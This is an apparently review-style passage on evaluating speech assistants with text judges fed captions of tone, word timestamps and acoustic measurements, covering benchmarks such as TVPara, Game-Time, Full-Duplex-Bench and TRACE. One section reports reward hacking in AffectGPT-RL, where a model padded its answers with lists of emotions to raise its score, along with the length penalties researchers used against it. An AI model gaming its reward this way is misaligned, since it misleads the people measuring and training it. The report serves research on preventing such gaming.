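*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) describes two attempts to fix this inside the network, tested on 3,594 conflicts between words and voice. One amplified the audio signal in the model, and the other used back-patching, which feeds a model's later internal states back into earlier layers. Neither restored answers based on the audio. Back-patching also failed on the word-recognition conflicts that other researchers had designed it for, so its failure on tone reveals little about the cause.

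### PolyTone: one sentence in several styles

Yang and colleagues changed the training data instead. In PolyTone training, the captioner learns from sets of clips that share a sentence but differ in style. One clip of the interview sentence might sound happy and another sad, each with the matching label. If every sentence c occurs equally often in every style s, then

P(s | c) = P(s)

The words carry no information about the label, so a captioner that relies on them can do no better than guessing. It has to use the voice to lower its training error.

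The researchers synthesised 10,000 clips for each of four attributes. For comparison, they trained the same captioners on similar synthetic speech with no repeated sentences. They then passed each set of captions to the text judge and measured how well its scores correlated with those of human experts.

| Attribute of the user's speech | With PolyTone | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.039 |
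| Sarcasm | 0.703 | 0.669 | 0.034 |
| Gender | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.011 |
| Age | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.701 | 0.022 |

The gains are largest for emotion and sarcasm, as expected if those are the attributes captioners most often infer from the words. Replacing the captions with true labels gave an average of 0.776, so PolyTone closed a little under a third of the gap caused by captioner error.

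The test conditions probably make the method look better than it would in ordinary use. The benchmark's synthetic sentences are deliberately neutral, so guessing from the words doesn't help, whereas in ordinary conversation it would often give the right answer. The test speech also came from the same kinds of synthesiser as the training speech, although Yang and colleagues kept the topics and speakers separate.

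When making the emotional clips, the researchers discard those that emotion2vec scores low for the intended emotion, then fine-tune emotion2vec on the rest. This is a further weakness, because the captioner is trained mainly on emotion it could already recognise, with few examples of faint expression.

### Invented attributes

A captioner can also describe something that isn't in the recording. Bartelds and colleagues had synthetic voices with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, then asked the systems to name the accent. GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most 1 of 15 runs for any voice. It attributed an Australian voice to Italy, the subject of the passage, and cited acoustic details that the voice did not have. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus named the Indian accent in 13 of 15 runs and the Australian and French accents in 10 each, but it named the Nigerian accent only twice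 and never named the Mandarin accent.

Such supporting details make an invented accent more dangerous in an enriched transcript, because they look like evidence and the judge has no recording to check them against.

The speaking-style benchmark by Chandra, Sharma and colleagues also shows how invented details in captions relate to accuracy. Three text models score each caption separately on how well it matches the clip's known attributes and how much invented detail it contains. The table includes scores for SALMONN, an open audio language model, before and after the researchers trained it on their six kinds of style caption.

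| Captioner | Match with record (1–10, higher is better) | Invention (0–10, lower is better) | Captions with severe invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 6.32 | 5.50 | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.75 | 3.86 | 18.2% |
| SALMONN | 4.68 | 4.66 | 29.5% |
| SALMONN, after style training | 7.35 | 4.04 | 20.5% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 3.88 | 6.43 | 63.8% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | 3.62 | 1.26 | 7.6% |

The two scores had a rank correlation of about zero across models. MOSS-Audio gave the best match of the untrained models but still invented a lot, perhaps because a captioner that gives more details gets more of them right and more of them wrong. Captions can also follow instructions well and still be inaccurate. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 8.21 out of 10 for following instructions but had the largest share of severe inventions.

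Style training helped on recordings like those in the training set. It made almost no difference on podcasts and YouTube clips from another collection, where SALMONN's match score was 6.28 without the training and 6.30 with it.

Since the judges in this benchmark also work from text, the researchers checked them against people. Thirteen listeners heard the recordings and chose between pairs of captions. The majority of listeners agreed with the judges on 85.9% of pairs, and on 73.3% of pairs with nearly equal scores. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for separating good captioners from bad ones than for separating two similar ones.

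### Weak, mixed and noisy speech

Speech is often harder to caption in practice than in studio recordings. *TVPara* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used speech from 19 television series, where 67.2% of clips express some emotion and 36.2% contain background sound. For single utterances, a language model compared each caption with one that human annotators had corrected, and scored four attributes from 0 to 4.

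| Captioner | Emotion | Pace | Pitch | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.74 | 2.02 | 1.41 | 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained on TVPara | 0.99 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 2.33 |
| SALMONN | 1.45 | 2.74 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| SALMONN, trained on TVPara | 1.52 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 3.58 |

Emotion is the weakest attribute in every row. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since volume has only three levels and a guess of "moderate" is at most one level off, while emotion has dozens of possible words. SALMONN may also have an advantage over Qwen2.5-Omni, because a SALMONN model drafted the captions and annotators initially left about 62% of the drafts unchanged when correcting them.

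Noise alone doesn't explain the low emotion scores. Compared with their emotion scores on television speech, the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni scored slightly higher on cleaner interview recordings (0.84), but SALMONN scored lower (1.25). The comparison is rough because the interviews are mostly calm. Noise may still matter, because on a series not used in training, the average improvement was 32.4% for clips with background sound and 19.9% for clips without.

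A captioner can improve its volume score without making better use of the audio. Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted volume with the measured energy of each clip. With training, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.85 for SALMONN but stayed at about 0.03 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's volume score on the unseen series still rose from 1.47 to 2.44, because it had learned which volume words were common in the training captions. This is another reason to measure loudness directly.

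Longer speech is harder to caption, partly because emotions change. In TVPara's clips of three to five utterances, 55.5% of neighbouring utterances differ in emotion. When the untrained SALMONN described such sequences, its pace score fell from 2.74 to 1.21 and its emotion score from 1.45 to 1.09. Many spoken replies run to several sentences, so these lower scores may better predict how a captioner will perform in a judging pipeline.

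Sarcasm mixes feelings within a single utterance. Chen and colleagues found that models often detected the clash between words and voice but labelled most sarcastic clips "ridicule" or "frustration", including many that annotators had labelled anger, disgust or sadness. These labels would show a judge that something was wrong, but not whether the user needed an apology or sympathy.

Captioners also have trouble with faint expression and synthetic voices. Yang and colleagues noticed that AudioReasoner, their tone captioner, tended to describe two speech synthesisers, CosyVoice and YourTTS, as calm, neutral or flat. It may have missed some warmth in these voices, but "flat" may also have been correct, since the human experts rated them below two more expressive synthesisers that read the same replies.

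### When listeners disagree

People often disagree about how the same voice sounds, so a caption that differs from the reference label is not always wrong. Suppose ten listeners label the user's remark about the interview, and six choose "anxious", three "neutral" and one "sad". Accuracy against the majority label treats the captions "neutral" and "excited" as equally wrong, although three listeners chose "neutral" and none chose "excited".

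A more informative measure is how often a caption matches a randomly chosen listener. "Anxious" matches 60% of the time, "neutral" 30% and "excited" never. Two different listeners match each other 40% of the time (36 of the 90 ordered pairs), so a captioner that writes "neutral" does slightly worse than a typical person, while "excited" is a clear error. Subtracting the captioner's average agreement with listeners from the listeners' average agreement with each other, over many clips, gives an estimate of the captioner's own error.

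By this standard, the low accuracies in Chen and colleagues' test overstate how badly the models perform. Some of the clips come from IEMOCAP, where Hu and Choi found weak agreement between annotators, so even a careful human listener would disagree with many of the official labels.

Bartelds and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by checking their recordings with five people. All five recognised the intended distress, fear or sarcasm in every marked clip. When older voices read lines written for a young child, the listeners' median age estimates ranged from 40 to 85 years, while GPT Realtime 2's were about five years. Disagreement between listeners cannot explain this error.

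For TVPara, two annotators independently reviewed about an hour of draft captions and agreed on whether the caption needed correcting for 87% of clips. The overall rate of flagged drafts at that stage was 38%. If these two annotators each flagged that share, chance alone would produce 53% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.72. That is fairly good, but it is only a rough indication, because agreeing that a caption is wrong is easier than agreeing on what it should say. Only one annotator corrected each of the remaining clips, so the reference captions partly reflect individual opinion.

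What counts as a captioning error also depends on which listeners set the standard. Yang and colleagues had ten people from outside their expert group rate replies, and they tended to give higher scores than the experts did. The researchers suggest that untrained listeners may take a slightly sad voice for a neutral one. A captioner that misses such sadness would be wrong by the experts' standard but would agree with many ordinary users.

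### A captioner that learned to list emotions

Free-text captions let a captioner name several emotions, which suits mixed states but makes scoring harder. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips from their sound and picture. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn a higher reward. The reward compared the model's words with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotion words, so synonyms of the right answer also counted.

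The model began to write long lists of emotions because the reward did not penalize synonyms and each additional emotion was another chance to match the answer key. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. A speech model trained on a captioner's output can exploit the captioner in a similar way.

Lian and colleagues countered this by multiplying the reward by a length penalty. If the key has m words and the model writes n, the penalty is 1 as long as n is no greater than m. For longer lists they tried three formulas:

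P₁ = 1 / (n − m + 1)

P₂ = m / n

P₃ = log m / log n

If the key has three words and the answer has nine, the model keeps 14% of its reward under P₁, 33% under P₂ and 50% under P₃. P₃ usually reduces the reward least, but if the key has only one word, it reduces the reward to zero for any longer answer, because log 1 is 0.

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with P₃, 67.79 with P₂ and 67.60 with P₁. The researchers prefer P₂ or P₃ because P₁, the strictest, also made the reward deteriorate during training. The small drop in score may not be a real loss of accuracy, because the evaluation used the same kind of measure as the reward and so also favoured long lists.

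A shorter description of the user's emotion is better for a text judge. If a captioner describes the user as "anxious, hopeful, tense, excited", the judge can justify a cheerful reply as easily as a reassuring one.

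## Adding timestamps, pauses and overlaps

A tone description covers how a voice sounds but rarely when it speaks. A warm, well-chosen reply can still annoy the user if it starts three seconds late or overlaps the end of the question. A text judge can account for this if the transcript gives a start and end time for each word. Timing matters most for full-duplex models, which listen while they speak. They can interrupt, give way, or murmur an acknowledgement such as "mm-hm" (a backchannel) without taking over the conversation.

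### Where word times come from

Word times come either from the speech recogniser or from a forced aligner, a tool that receives the words in advance and only has to locate them in the recording. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, compares the main designs. Classic aligners, such as the Montreal Forced Aligner, work in four steps:

1. A pronunciation dictionary turns the words into the expected sequence of speech sounds.
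2. An acoustic model scores how well each 10-millisecond frame of the recording matches each sound.
3. A search finds the best-scoring way to assign every frame to a sound or to silence, keeping the sounds in order.
4. Each word starts at the first frame of its first sound and ends at the last frame of its last sound.

Many newer aligners use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that rewards a network for producing the right characters in the right order, whatever their timing. The network learns to mark each character with a brief spike and to label the other frames "blank". In Zolkepli's measurements on read speech, a word's first spike came a median of 33 ms after the word began, and its last spike ended 26 ms before the word ended. An aligner that treats these spikes as the word's edges therefore adds gaps between words that the speaker ran together. In Malaysian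 speech collections aligned with one such tool, at least 99.95% of word boundaries had a gap, and about half had one of 0.1 seconds or more. Most of these supposed pauses fell in the middle of speech.

Other tools recover word times from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, by checking which part of the audio the network attended to as it transcribed each word. One of them, Whisper-timestamped, can hide pauses because, according to *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation* (2025), it gives a single time for the end of one word and the start of the next.

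### One timeline from two channels

Testers usually record the user and the assistant on separate tracks with a shared clock. *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) transcribes each track, uses an aligner to find when each word was spoken, interleaves the two transcripts by time and marks where both parties speak at once. Here is the interview exchange in that form, with invented times in seconds.

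| Start | End | User's channel | Assistant's channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.50 | They've moved my interview | |
| 2.40 | 3.50 | to tomorrow morning | |
| 4.20 | 5.30 | | That's short notice |
| 6.50 | 8.10 | | What worries you most about it |
| 7.80 | 8.50 | Everything | |

Four measures follow directly:

- response delay = start of reply − end of user's turn = 4.20 − 3.50 = 0.70 s
- longest pause in the reply = 6.50 − 5.30 = 1.20 s
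- overlap = earlier end − later start = 8.10 − 7.80 = 0.30 s
- speaking rate = 60 × 9 words / 3.90 s ≈ 138 words per minute

A negative response delay means that the assistant started before the user had finished. The overlap here is not the assistant's fault, because the user answered before the assistant had finished its question. The speaking rate is 138 words per minute with the pause included and 200 without it. A judge that reads the lower figure might call the voice unhurried, although the assistant spoke quickly and then paused.

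The user also paused for 0.90 seconds mid-sentence, longer than the assistant waited before replying. An assistant that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn would have cut in after "interview".

### Game-Time: judging timed tasks from text

Chang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Game-Time* whether a language model can judge timing from such a transcript. They took the idea for the benchmark from children's language games, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which players speak on a shared beat. The benchmark has 700 basic items, such as counting, repeating a sentence or playing a role, and 775 timed items, most of which add a timing constraint to a basic task. For example, "Count from one to ten in 10 seconds" adds a time limit to counting.

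| Timed family | Subtasks (25 items each) | What the speech model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Time-Fast | 10 | Finish within a given time |
| Time-Slow | 7 | Take at least a given time |
| Time-Silence | 4 | Stay silent for a given time before answering |
| Tempo-Interval | 4 | Leave a given gap between words |
| Tempo-Adhere | 4 | Match a tempo that the user demonstrates |
| SimulShadow | 1 | Repeat each word while the user is still talking |
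| SimulCue | 1 | Speak at the same moment as the user |

Whisper-medium timestamped the words in both channels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the timestamped transcript and scored how well the model had followed the instruction. The researchers tested five speech systems and a reference system that received the user's word times in advance, so it could time its replies to match. In rock-paper-scissors, it could place "Scissors!" exactly on the user's "Shoot!". This system could not work in a live conversation, but it gave the judge and the human raters examples of good timing.

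GPT-realtime, the strongest of the real systems, handled most basic tasks. Nearly all systems got much worse when timing mattered. They could speed up or slow down somewhat, but they failed to hold a silence and had trouble keeping a tempo or speaking along with the user.

Three people rated each of 140 timed replies. The text judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.677 with their ratings, compared with 0.643 for Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the audio, which the researchers found more expensive. The text judge also led on Pearson's r, 0.675 to 0.625. With only 140 replies, leads of this size could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that the text judge did about as well for less money. Human ratings are also an imperfect reference. Chang and colleagues suggest that a judge with timestamps may be more objective than a person about whether a silence lasted ten seconds.

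### Other tests that use timed transcripts

The best-known benchmark series is Full-Duplex-Bench, which *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) distinguishes from the unrelated FD-Bench. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), version 1.0 measures how often and how quickly a model takes the turn, and uses a language model only to rate the relevance of replies after interruptions. Version 1.5 adds situations such as background speech and a user talking to someone else.

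*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge timing. A second speech model plays the user, the Parakeet recogniser transcribes both tracks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each change of speaker from 1 to 5. The top score requires "minimal overlap or awkward pauses", with no limit in seconds. On 120 sessions, the judge's timing scores correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.68 for following instructions. The researchers attribute the lower figure to timing being subjective, though the scale's loose wording may also contribute.

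Tang and colleagues give a speech model a rule, such as "listen silently" or "interrupt when the user contradicts an earlier statement", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges from the merged transcript whether the model obeyed. The judge matched human annotators on 88.9% of 180 verdicts (Cohen's kappa of about 0.75). Most of its errors involved mistakes in the transcript or a misreading of the rule.

Overall accuracy can be high even when the judge is poor at recognising rare behaviours. Annotators accepted only three of 30 sampled replies that should have included a backchannel. The judge was right on 90% of the 30, the same score it would have got by rejecting every reply, and it recognised only one of the three good ones.

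### How far off the times are

Zolkepli compared aligners' word boundaries with boundaries marked by hand. The table gives the errors in milliseconds. The last column estimates how much each tool stretches or shrinks the gap between two words, by subtracting the typical error at word ends from the typical error at word starts.

| Tool | Average error, read speech | Average error, phone calls | Word starts | Word ends | Effect on a gap |
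|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Forced Aligner | 19.1 | 36.5 | 3 early | 2 late | 5 shorter |
| Qwen3-ForcedAligner | 30.1 | 42.3 | 4 early | 2 early | 2 shorter |
| ctc-forced-aligner, default | 46.8 | 71.6 | 34 late | 22 early | 56 longer |
| WhisperX | 46.9 | 53.7 | 60 late | 1 late | 59 longer |
| stable-ts | 77.5 | 67.2 | 22 early | 51 early | 29 longer |

In one study, human transcribers differed by 26 ms on average in where they placed the same boundary, so the best tools are close to human precision on clean speech.

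Recognisers' own timestamps can be much worse. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *FA-Bench* that Whisper places words about 150 ms too early. Passing its words to the WhisperX aligner cut the average error on read speech from 148 to 35 ms. Whisper shifts starts and ends by about the same amount, so the error mostly cancels out of a response delay if Whisper times both channels, but not if the user's times come from the script of a synthetic recording. Across systems, the hardest boundary to place was the end of an utterance, which response delay depends on.

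Errors of this size can change verdicts near a strict limit, though they can't turn a 0.70-second delay into a slow reply. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu et al., 2026) fails a reply that starts more than 50 ms before the user finishes. If a reply started 90 ms early and the aligner added 59 ms to the gap, it would appear only 31 ms early and pass. The same error would fail a correction that came 270 ms after the user's mistake, because the limit for corrections is 300 ms.

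The recording can introduce much larger errors. The interface for OpenAI's GPT-Live leaves out silent frames, and joining the remaining audio would have put the last words of long conversations about 5 seconds too early. The server's clock also drifted, gaining a median of 6% on the recording, or 3.6 seconds per minute. Parakeet often stretched the last word of an utterance into the following silence, which makes the next delay look shorter. In some tests, the team corrected for this by using a speech detector to find where the sound stopped.

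Timestamps may be accurate but reflect network delay as much as the model's own timing. GPT-Live passed 86% of timing items when measured where the user would hear it, but 56% after He and colleagues removed a delay of about 1.5 seconds. On items where the user paused mid-sentence, its passes fell from 23 of 30 to 2, because the delay had hidden the model's tendency to start too early. The 86% figure is the right one for a user's experience over that connection, but the 56% figure is better for comparing models.

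### Words that the recogniser drops or invents

Speech recognisers tend to leave out hesitations. In *UMAI*, Kim (2026) found that Qwen3-ASR, the recogniser in *Instruct-FD*, transcribed only 6.6% of the "uh"s and "um"s in recorded meetings and omitted many cut-off words and repetitions. If the user says "my interview, um, to tomorrow morning" and the assistant starts talking during the "um", a transcript without the "um" shows the assistant starting during a silence. A judge could then mistake the interruption for a quick reply.

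Kim's method recovers missing fillers from the recogniser's internal states without changing any other word. It raised the share of fillers found in meetings to 74.0% and added 14% to the processing time. Whisper has no setting for keeping fillers. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that a suitable prompt can make it more likely to keep them, but often makes it add words that nobody spoke.

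A recogniser can also miss a quiet "mm-hm", and a judge may then fail the assistant for not acknowledging the user. Evidence from whispered speech suggests this risk is real. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that four recognition systems left out 26–32% of whispered words, while the others left out at most 3%.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which Whisper writes sentences for audio that contains only silence or noise. It also cites an earlier study of more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on language loss, in which about 1% of transcriptions contained invented phrases or sentences. Whisper has many chances to make this error on two-channel recordings, because each track is silent while the other party talks. If it invents a sentence on the assistant's track while the user is talking, the transcript could show an interruption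 that never happened.

A speech detector can remove silent stretches before recognition, but a strict one also removes quiet speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, making the detector less strict cut the share of whispered words that one recogniser missed from 32.2% to 5.7%.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) skips speech recognition and builds its transcript from the text that each speech model generates as it speaks. This avoids recognition errors, but the judge may not detect when a model mispronounces or swallows a word that appears in its text. The paper's judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 89.3% of cases.

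### Thoughtful pauses and broken ones

Even perfect timestamps can't show whether the 1.20-second pause in the example was good. The times would be the same whether the voice trailed off gently after "That's short notice" and took a breath, as if the assistant were considering the user's problem, or the sound cut out and came back, as if the connection had failed.

The words around a pause give the judge some evidence of whether it was deliberate or a fault. A pause between sentences is more likely to sound deliberate than one between "what" and "worries", and a repeated word after a pause suggests a fault. For more evidence, the judge needs a description of the sound around the pause, such as "voice falls, audible breath", which reintroduces the captioner's errors.

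Whether an interruption was welcome also depends on tone. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) compared how a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge and people rated the appropriateness of a model's timing. The Spearman correlation was 0.719 for backchannels and 0.637 for interruptions. The paper attributes the lower figure to interruptions depending on a more complex mix of meaning and vocal cues, but 50 samples of each are too few to establish that the correlations differ.

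### When to leave the arithmetic to code

If a verdict depends only on timestamps and a time limit, a program should calculate it. In a sample verdict from *Instruct-FD*, the rule required the assistant to acknowledge an interruption immediately. The user's second "wait" ended at 14.64 seconds, and the assistant said "Oh sorry" at 17.12. The judge listed both times but didn't subtract them, and it called the 2.48-second delay "immediate".

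Fixed rules can also fail. Chang and colleagues found them too rigid, because a rule would count a harmless opening such as "Okay, I'll start now" against a time limit. In *InteractionBench*, a length rule discarded five correct GPT-Live answers, such as "Twelve", before the judge could read them, and the researchers had to restore them by hand.

The limits are also a matter of choice. The 50 ms limit used by He and colleagues is stricter than ordinary conversation, since they cite a finding that people typically start speaking 151 ms before the other person finishes. Relaxing it to 300 ms changed the score of only one of seven systems, but allowing backchannels during the user's pauses raised PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model, from 21 passes out of 28 to 25. *TurnBench* (2026) argues that scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each benchmark defines backchannels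 and interruptions in its own way.

It usually works best to have the language model find the relevant words and a program subtract the timestamps. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the series, does this for assistants that look up information. GPT-4o finds the sentence that contains the answer, and a formula calculates its delay. This separates the time to the answer from the time to the first word, which matters for Ultravox, a voice model that started speaking after 3.88 seconds on average, usually with something like "Let me check on that", but took 8.40 seconds to give the answer.

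The program can then add a line such as "response delay 0.70 s" to the enriched transcript, so the judge only has to decide whether the delay suited the conversation. If the difference between a measurement and a limit is within the aligner's usual error, the program should mark the measurement as too close to call.

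## Prompting the judge and combining its verdicts

The prompt sets the questions the judge must answer about a transcript's words, delivery and timing, and the answers it may give. A program may then merge several answers into one verdict. TRACE, the method of Chandra and colleagues, works this way and needs no training. Off-the-shelf tools write a record of each reply, a language model compares two records, and a fixed rule combines the model's verdicts.

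### What TRACE gives the judge

| Part of the record | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Whisper | Transcript of the reply |
| Emotion | emotion2vec | Nine scores, including "other" and "unknown" |
| Accent | Accent classifier | Similarity to sixteen accents |
| Audio quality | DNSMOS, which predicts listeners' quality ratings | Four scores from 1 to 5 |
| Pitch, loudness and rate | Signal processing | Averages, variation, a series of values across the reply, and words per minute with and without pauses |

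The prompt explains most fields with a short phrase, such as "higher is better" for the quality scores, but gives no typical values for pitch or loudness. The sample record lists twenty pitch values between 91 and 185 Hz without matching them to words, so a judge can see that the pitch rose but not which word the speaker stressed.

The record covers only the replies. The prompt includes the user's request as text but has no field for the user's voice, so the judge would not detect that the user with the interview is anxious. Yet the prompt also requires the judge to assess whether each reply shows a correct reading of the user's emotion. This omission probably matters less on SpeakBench, where requests call for particular vocal styles, than on S2S-Arena, where some items test whether a model detects the user's tone.

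### Three verdicts and four labels

The judge compares the two replies on content, voice quality and paralinguistics, with a separate label for each. It can name either reply as the winner or answer "both good" or "both bad". The labelling procedure has two steps:

1. Decide whether each reply is acceptable on that dimension.
2. If only one is acceptable, it wins. If neither is, the label is "both bad". If both are, name the better one or answer "both good".

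The prompt instructs the judge to name a winner only for a "clear and obvious difference", to treat minor differences as ties, and to write its reasoning before the labels. Putting the reasoning first is sensible because a language model generates text in order, so the labels can draw on the reasoning.

The plain-transcript judge and the audio judge get the same instructions, except that the plain-transcript judge is allowed to guess when the words don't contain the necessary information.

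Having two kinds of tie keeps the judge from picking a winner when both replies are unacceptable. But a winning label still doesn't show whether the losing reply was also acceptable.

### Two rules for the overall label

The judge never gives an overall verdict. A program calculates it from the three labels, with a different rule for each dataset.

For SpeakBench, the reply that wins on content wins overall. If content is a tie, the reply that wins on paralinguistics wins overall, and if that is also a tie, the reply that wins on voice quality does. If all three are ties, the overall label is the content label.

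For S2S-Arena, the program converts each label into a pair of marks, one for each reply: A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1), "both good" becomes (1, 1) and "both bad" becomes (0, 0). It then takes the lower mark for each reply:

overall = min(content, paralinguistics)

Voice quality matters only if the replies are "both good" on the other two dimensions. Chandra and colleagues call this rule an acceptability cap, because good words can't make up for unacceptable delivery. The table shows how the rules differ when the replies tie on voice quality.

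| Content | Paralinguistics | SpeakBench rule | S2S-Arena rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both good | A | A |
| A | Both bad | A | Both bad |
| A | B | A | Both bad |
| Both good | B | B | B |
| Both bad | B | B | Both bad |

The third row could describe the two replies to the user with the interview, if the judge prefers A's practical offer and B's calm voice. Neither rule then chooses B, the better reply. The S2S-Arena rule returns "both bad" because it treats the reply that loses on content as having unacceptable content, although the judge may have found B's words fine and A's slightly more useful. A developer could avoid this by asking the judge, for each dimension, both whether each reply is acceptable and which is better.

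### The movie-trailer alphabet

In one SpeakBench item, a user asks the assistant to recite the alphabet slowly in a deep, authoritative voice, like a movie-trailer narrator. Gemini 2.0 Flash recites it in a deep, human-sounding voice, then asks whether the user needs anything else. The other reply, from GPT-4o connected to a speech synthesiser, has a robotic voice. It starts by reading aloud what is apparently a stage direction about a hum in a deep, dramatic voice. After the alphabet it adds, "This fall, letters will never be the same."

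The human annotator rated the content "both good" and preferred Gemini's reply overall. The plain-transcript judge chose the other reply, understandably, since its words are more theatrical. The audio judge did too, despite having the recordings, while TRACE agreed with the annotator.

However, TRACE's content label was not "both good". The SpeakBench rule considers delivery only when content is tied, so the matching overall label doesn't prove that TRACE rated the content equally good and based its overall label on delivery.

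This example also shows that a text judge can mistake what a reply says about its voice for evidence of how it sounds. When Chandra and colleagues tested an audio judge on the original labels, they warned it not to prefer a reply that merely announces its tone. Their prompt for TRACE has no such warning, though a text judge needs one at least as much, because the spoken words and the description of the voice both reach it as text. TRACE does put the two in separate fields, which makes them harder to confuse.

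A second published example, from S2S-Arena, shows the effect of the acceptability cap. The annotator rated the two replies "both good" on content but "both bad" on handling the user's tone, and so "both bad" overall. All three judges preferred the first reply's content. The plain-transcript and audio judges rated the paralinguistics "both good", so they chose the first reply overall. TRACE rated the paralinguistics "both bad", so the cap made its overall label "both bad", which matched the annotator's.

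### Relabelling the test data

The datasets originally had only an overall preference for each pair. Chandra and colleagues relabelled 497 SpeakBench pairs and 314 English S2S-Arena pairs, first with an unguided overall verdict and then with the three separate labels and a new overall one. They measured human-human agreement using a second rating of a random subset.

The new labels rarely reversed a preference. Among pairs with a winner under both the old and new labels, the winner was the same in 94.2% of SpeakBench pairs and 92.9% of S2S-Arena pairs. The main change was in which pairs count as ties. S2S-Arena originally had no ties, but 201 of its 314 pairs are ties under the new labels, including 181 rated "both bad".

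Only two annotators, both students and native English speakers, produced the main labels, and each labelled one dataset. Every reference label is therefore one person's opinion, and any difference between the datasets may also reflect differences between the annotators. On SpeakBench, 77% of pairs are "both bad" on paralinguistics but only 17% are overall. On S2S-Arena, the figures are 55% and 58%. Chandra and colleagues attribute the contrast to the purposes of the datasets, but a more forgiving annotator on SpeakBench would produce the same pattern.

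This also affects the combining rules. The researchers justify the cap by the high share of "both bad" paralinguistics labels on S2S-Arena, so they tested the rule on labels that they had also used to help design it. A developer with a new dataset would have to choose a rule without knowing which one suits its listeners.

### Results against the other judges

The table gives accuracy on the new labels, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in every condition. The last row, calculated from the label counts, is the score for answering "both bad" every time.

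| | SpeakBench, overall | SpeakBench, paralinguistics | S2S-Arena, overall | S2S-Arena, paralinguistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio judge | 61.1% | 21.4% | 47.5% | 37.7% |
| Plain-transcript judge | 62.7% | 29.8% | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| TRACE | 68.6% | 39.6% | 57.0% | 48.1% |
| Human-human agreement | 60.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Always "both bad" | 17.1% | 77.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% |

TRACE has the highest overall accuracy of the three judges on both datasets. Its lead over the plain-transcript judge is unlikely to be due to chance on S2S-Arena (p = 0.0017), but the evidence is weaker on SpeakBench (p = 0.02).

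On S2S-Arena, the recovered share is (57.0 − 45.9) / (75.0 − 45.9), or 38%, for the overall label and 32% for paralinguistics. On SpeakBench, it is 19% for paralinguistics, and the overall share is not meaningful, as noted earlier.

The formula can also fail when human-human agreement is below the starting accuracy, as the voice quality results show. On SpeakBench, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 50.4% against human-human agreement of 60.0%, a recovered share of 52%. On S2S-Arena, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.6%, but the formula still gives 51% because human-human agreement was only 48.3%, which makes both the numerator and the denominator negative.

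Even the 38% is a rough estimate. The agreement percentages for S2S-Arena are consistent with a subset of 60 pairs. With so few pairs, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%, and the recovered share from 61% down to 28%.

The gain on SpeakBench was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. TRACE scored 62.1% against 60.6% for plain transcripts, or about seven more correct verdicts in 497. Chandra and colleagues caution that random variation in Gemini's output can move scores by about three points, so if GPT-4o varies as much, this gain could be noise. The records did improve GPT-4o's separate labels, from 29.8% to 36.2% on paralinguistics and from 32.1% to 50.0% on voice quality. This had little effect on the overall score, probably because delivery counts under the SpeakBench rule only when content is tied.

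With GPT-4o, TRACE cost about a third as much as the audio judge and about 50% more than the plain-transcript judge. Adding the acoustic records raised the cost of text input across the dataset from $1.28 to $2.83. Each additional correct verdict over plain transcripts cost about 19 cents.

### Comparing TRACE with a constant answer

Always answering "both bad" is more accurate than TRACE on paralinguistics in both datasets and slightly more accurate overall on S2S-Arena, even though it never identifies the better reply. So accuracy on these labels is poor evidence that a judge can tell good delivery from bad.

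The overall result on SpeakBench is much more convincing, because TRACE's 68.6% is far above two simple baselines. Always answering "both bad" gets 17%, and always naming the first reply would get about 37% if the winners were split evenly between the two positions.

Human-human agreement also looks better than it is when one label dominates. On SpeakBench paralinguistics, two raters who used the four labels at the rates in the full dataset would agree about 61% of the time by chance, so the observed 82% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.53. A fairer test of a judge would calculate its accuracy on each label and average the four results equally. A judge that always gave the same label would then score 25%.

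### How much comes from the rule and the emotion scores

Chandra and colleagues also tried combining the three labels by majority vote, the method used in *AudioJudge*.

| | SpeakBench, vote | SpeakBench, fixed rule | S2S-Arena, vote | S2S-Arena, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio judge | 58.0% | 61.1% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Plain-transcript judge | 61.2% | 62.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| TRACE | 66.5% | 68.6% | 40.4% | 57.0% |

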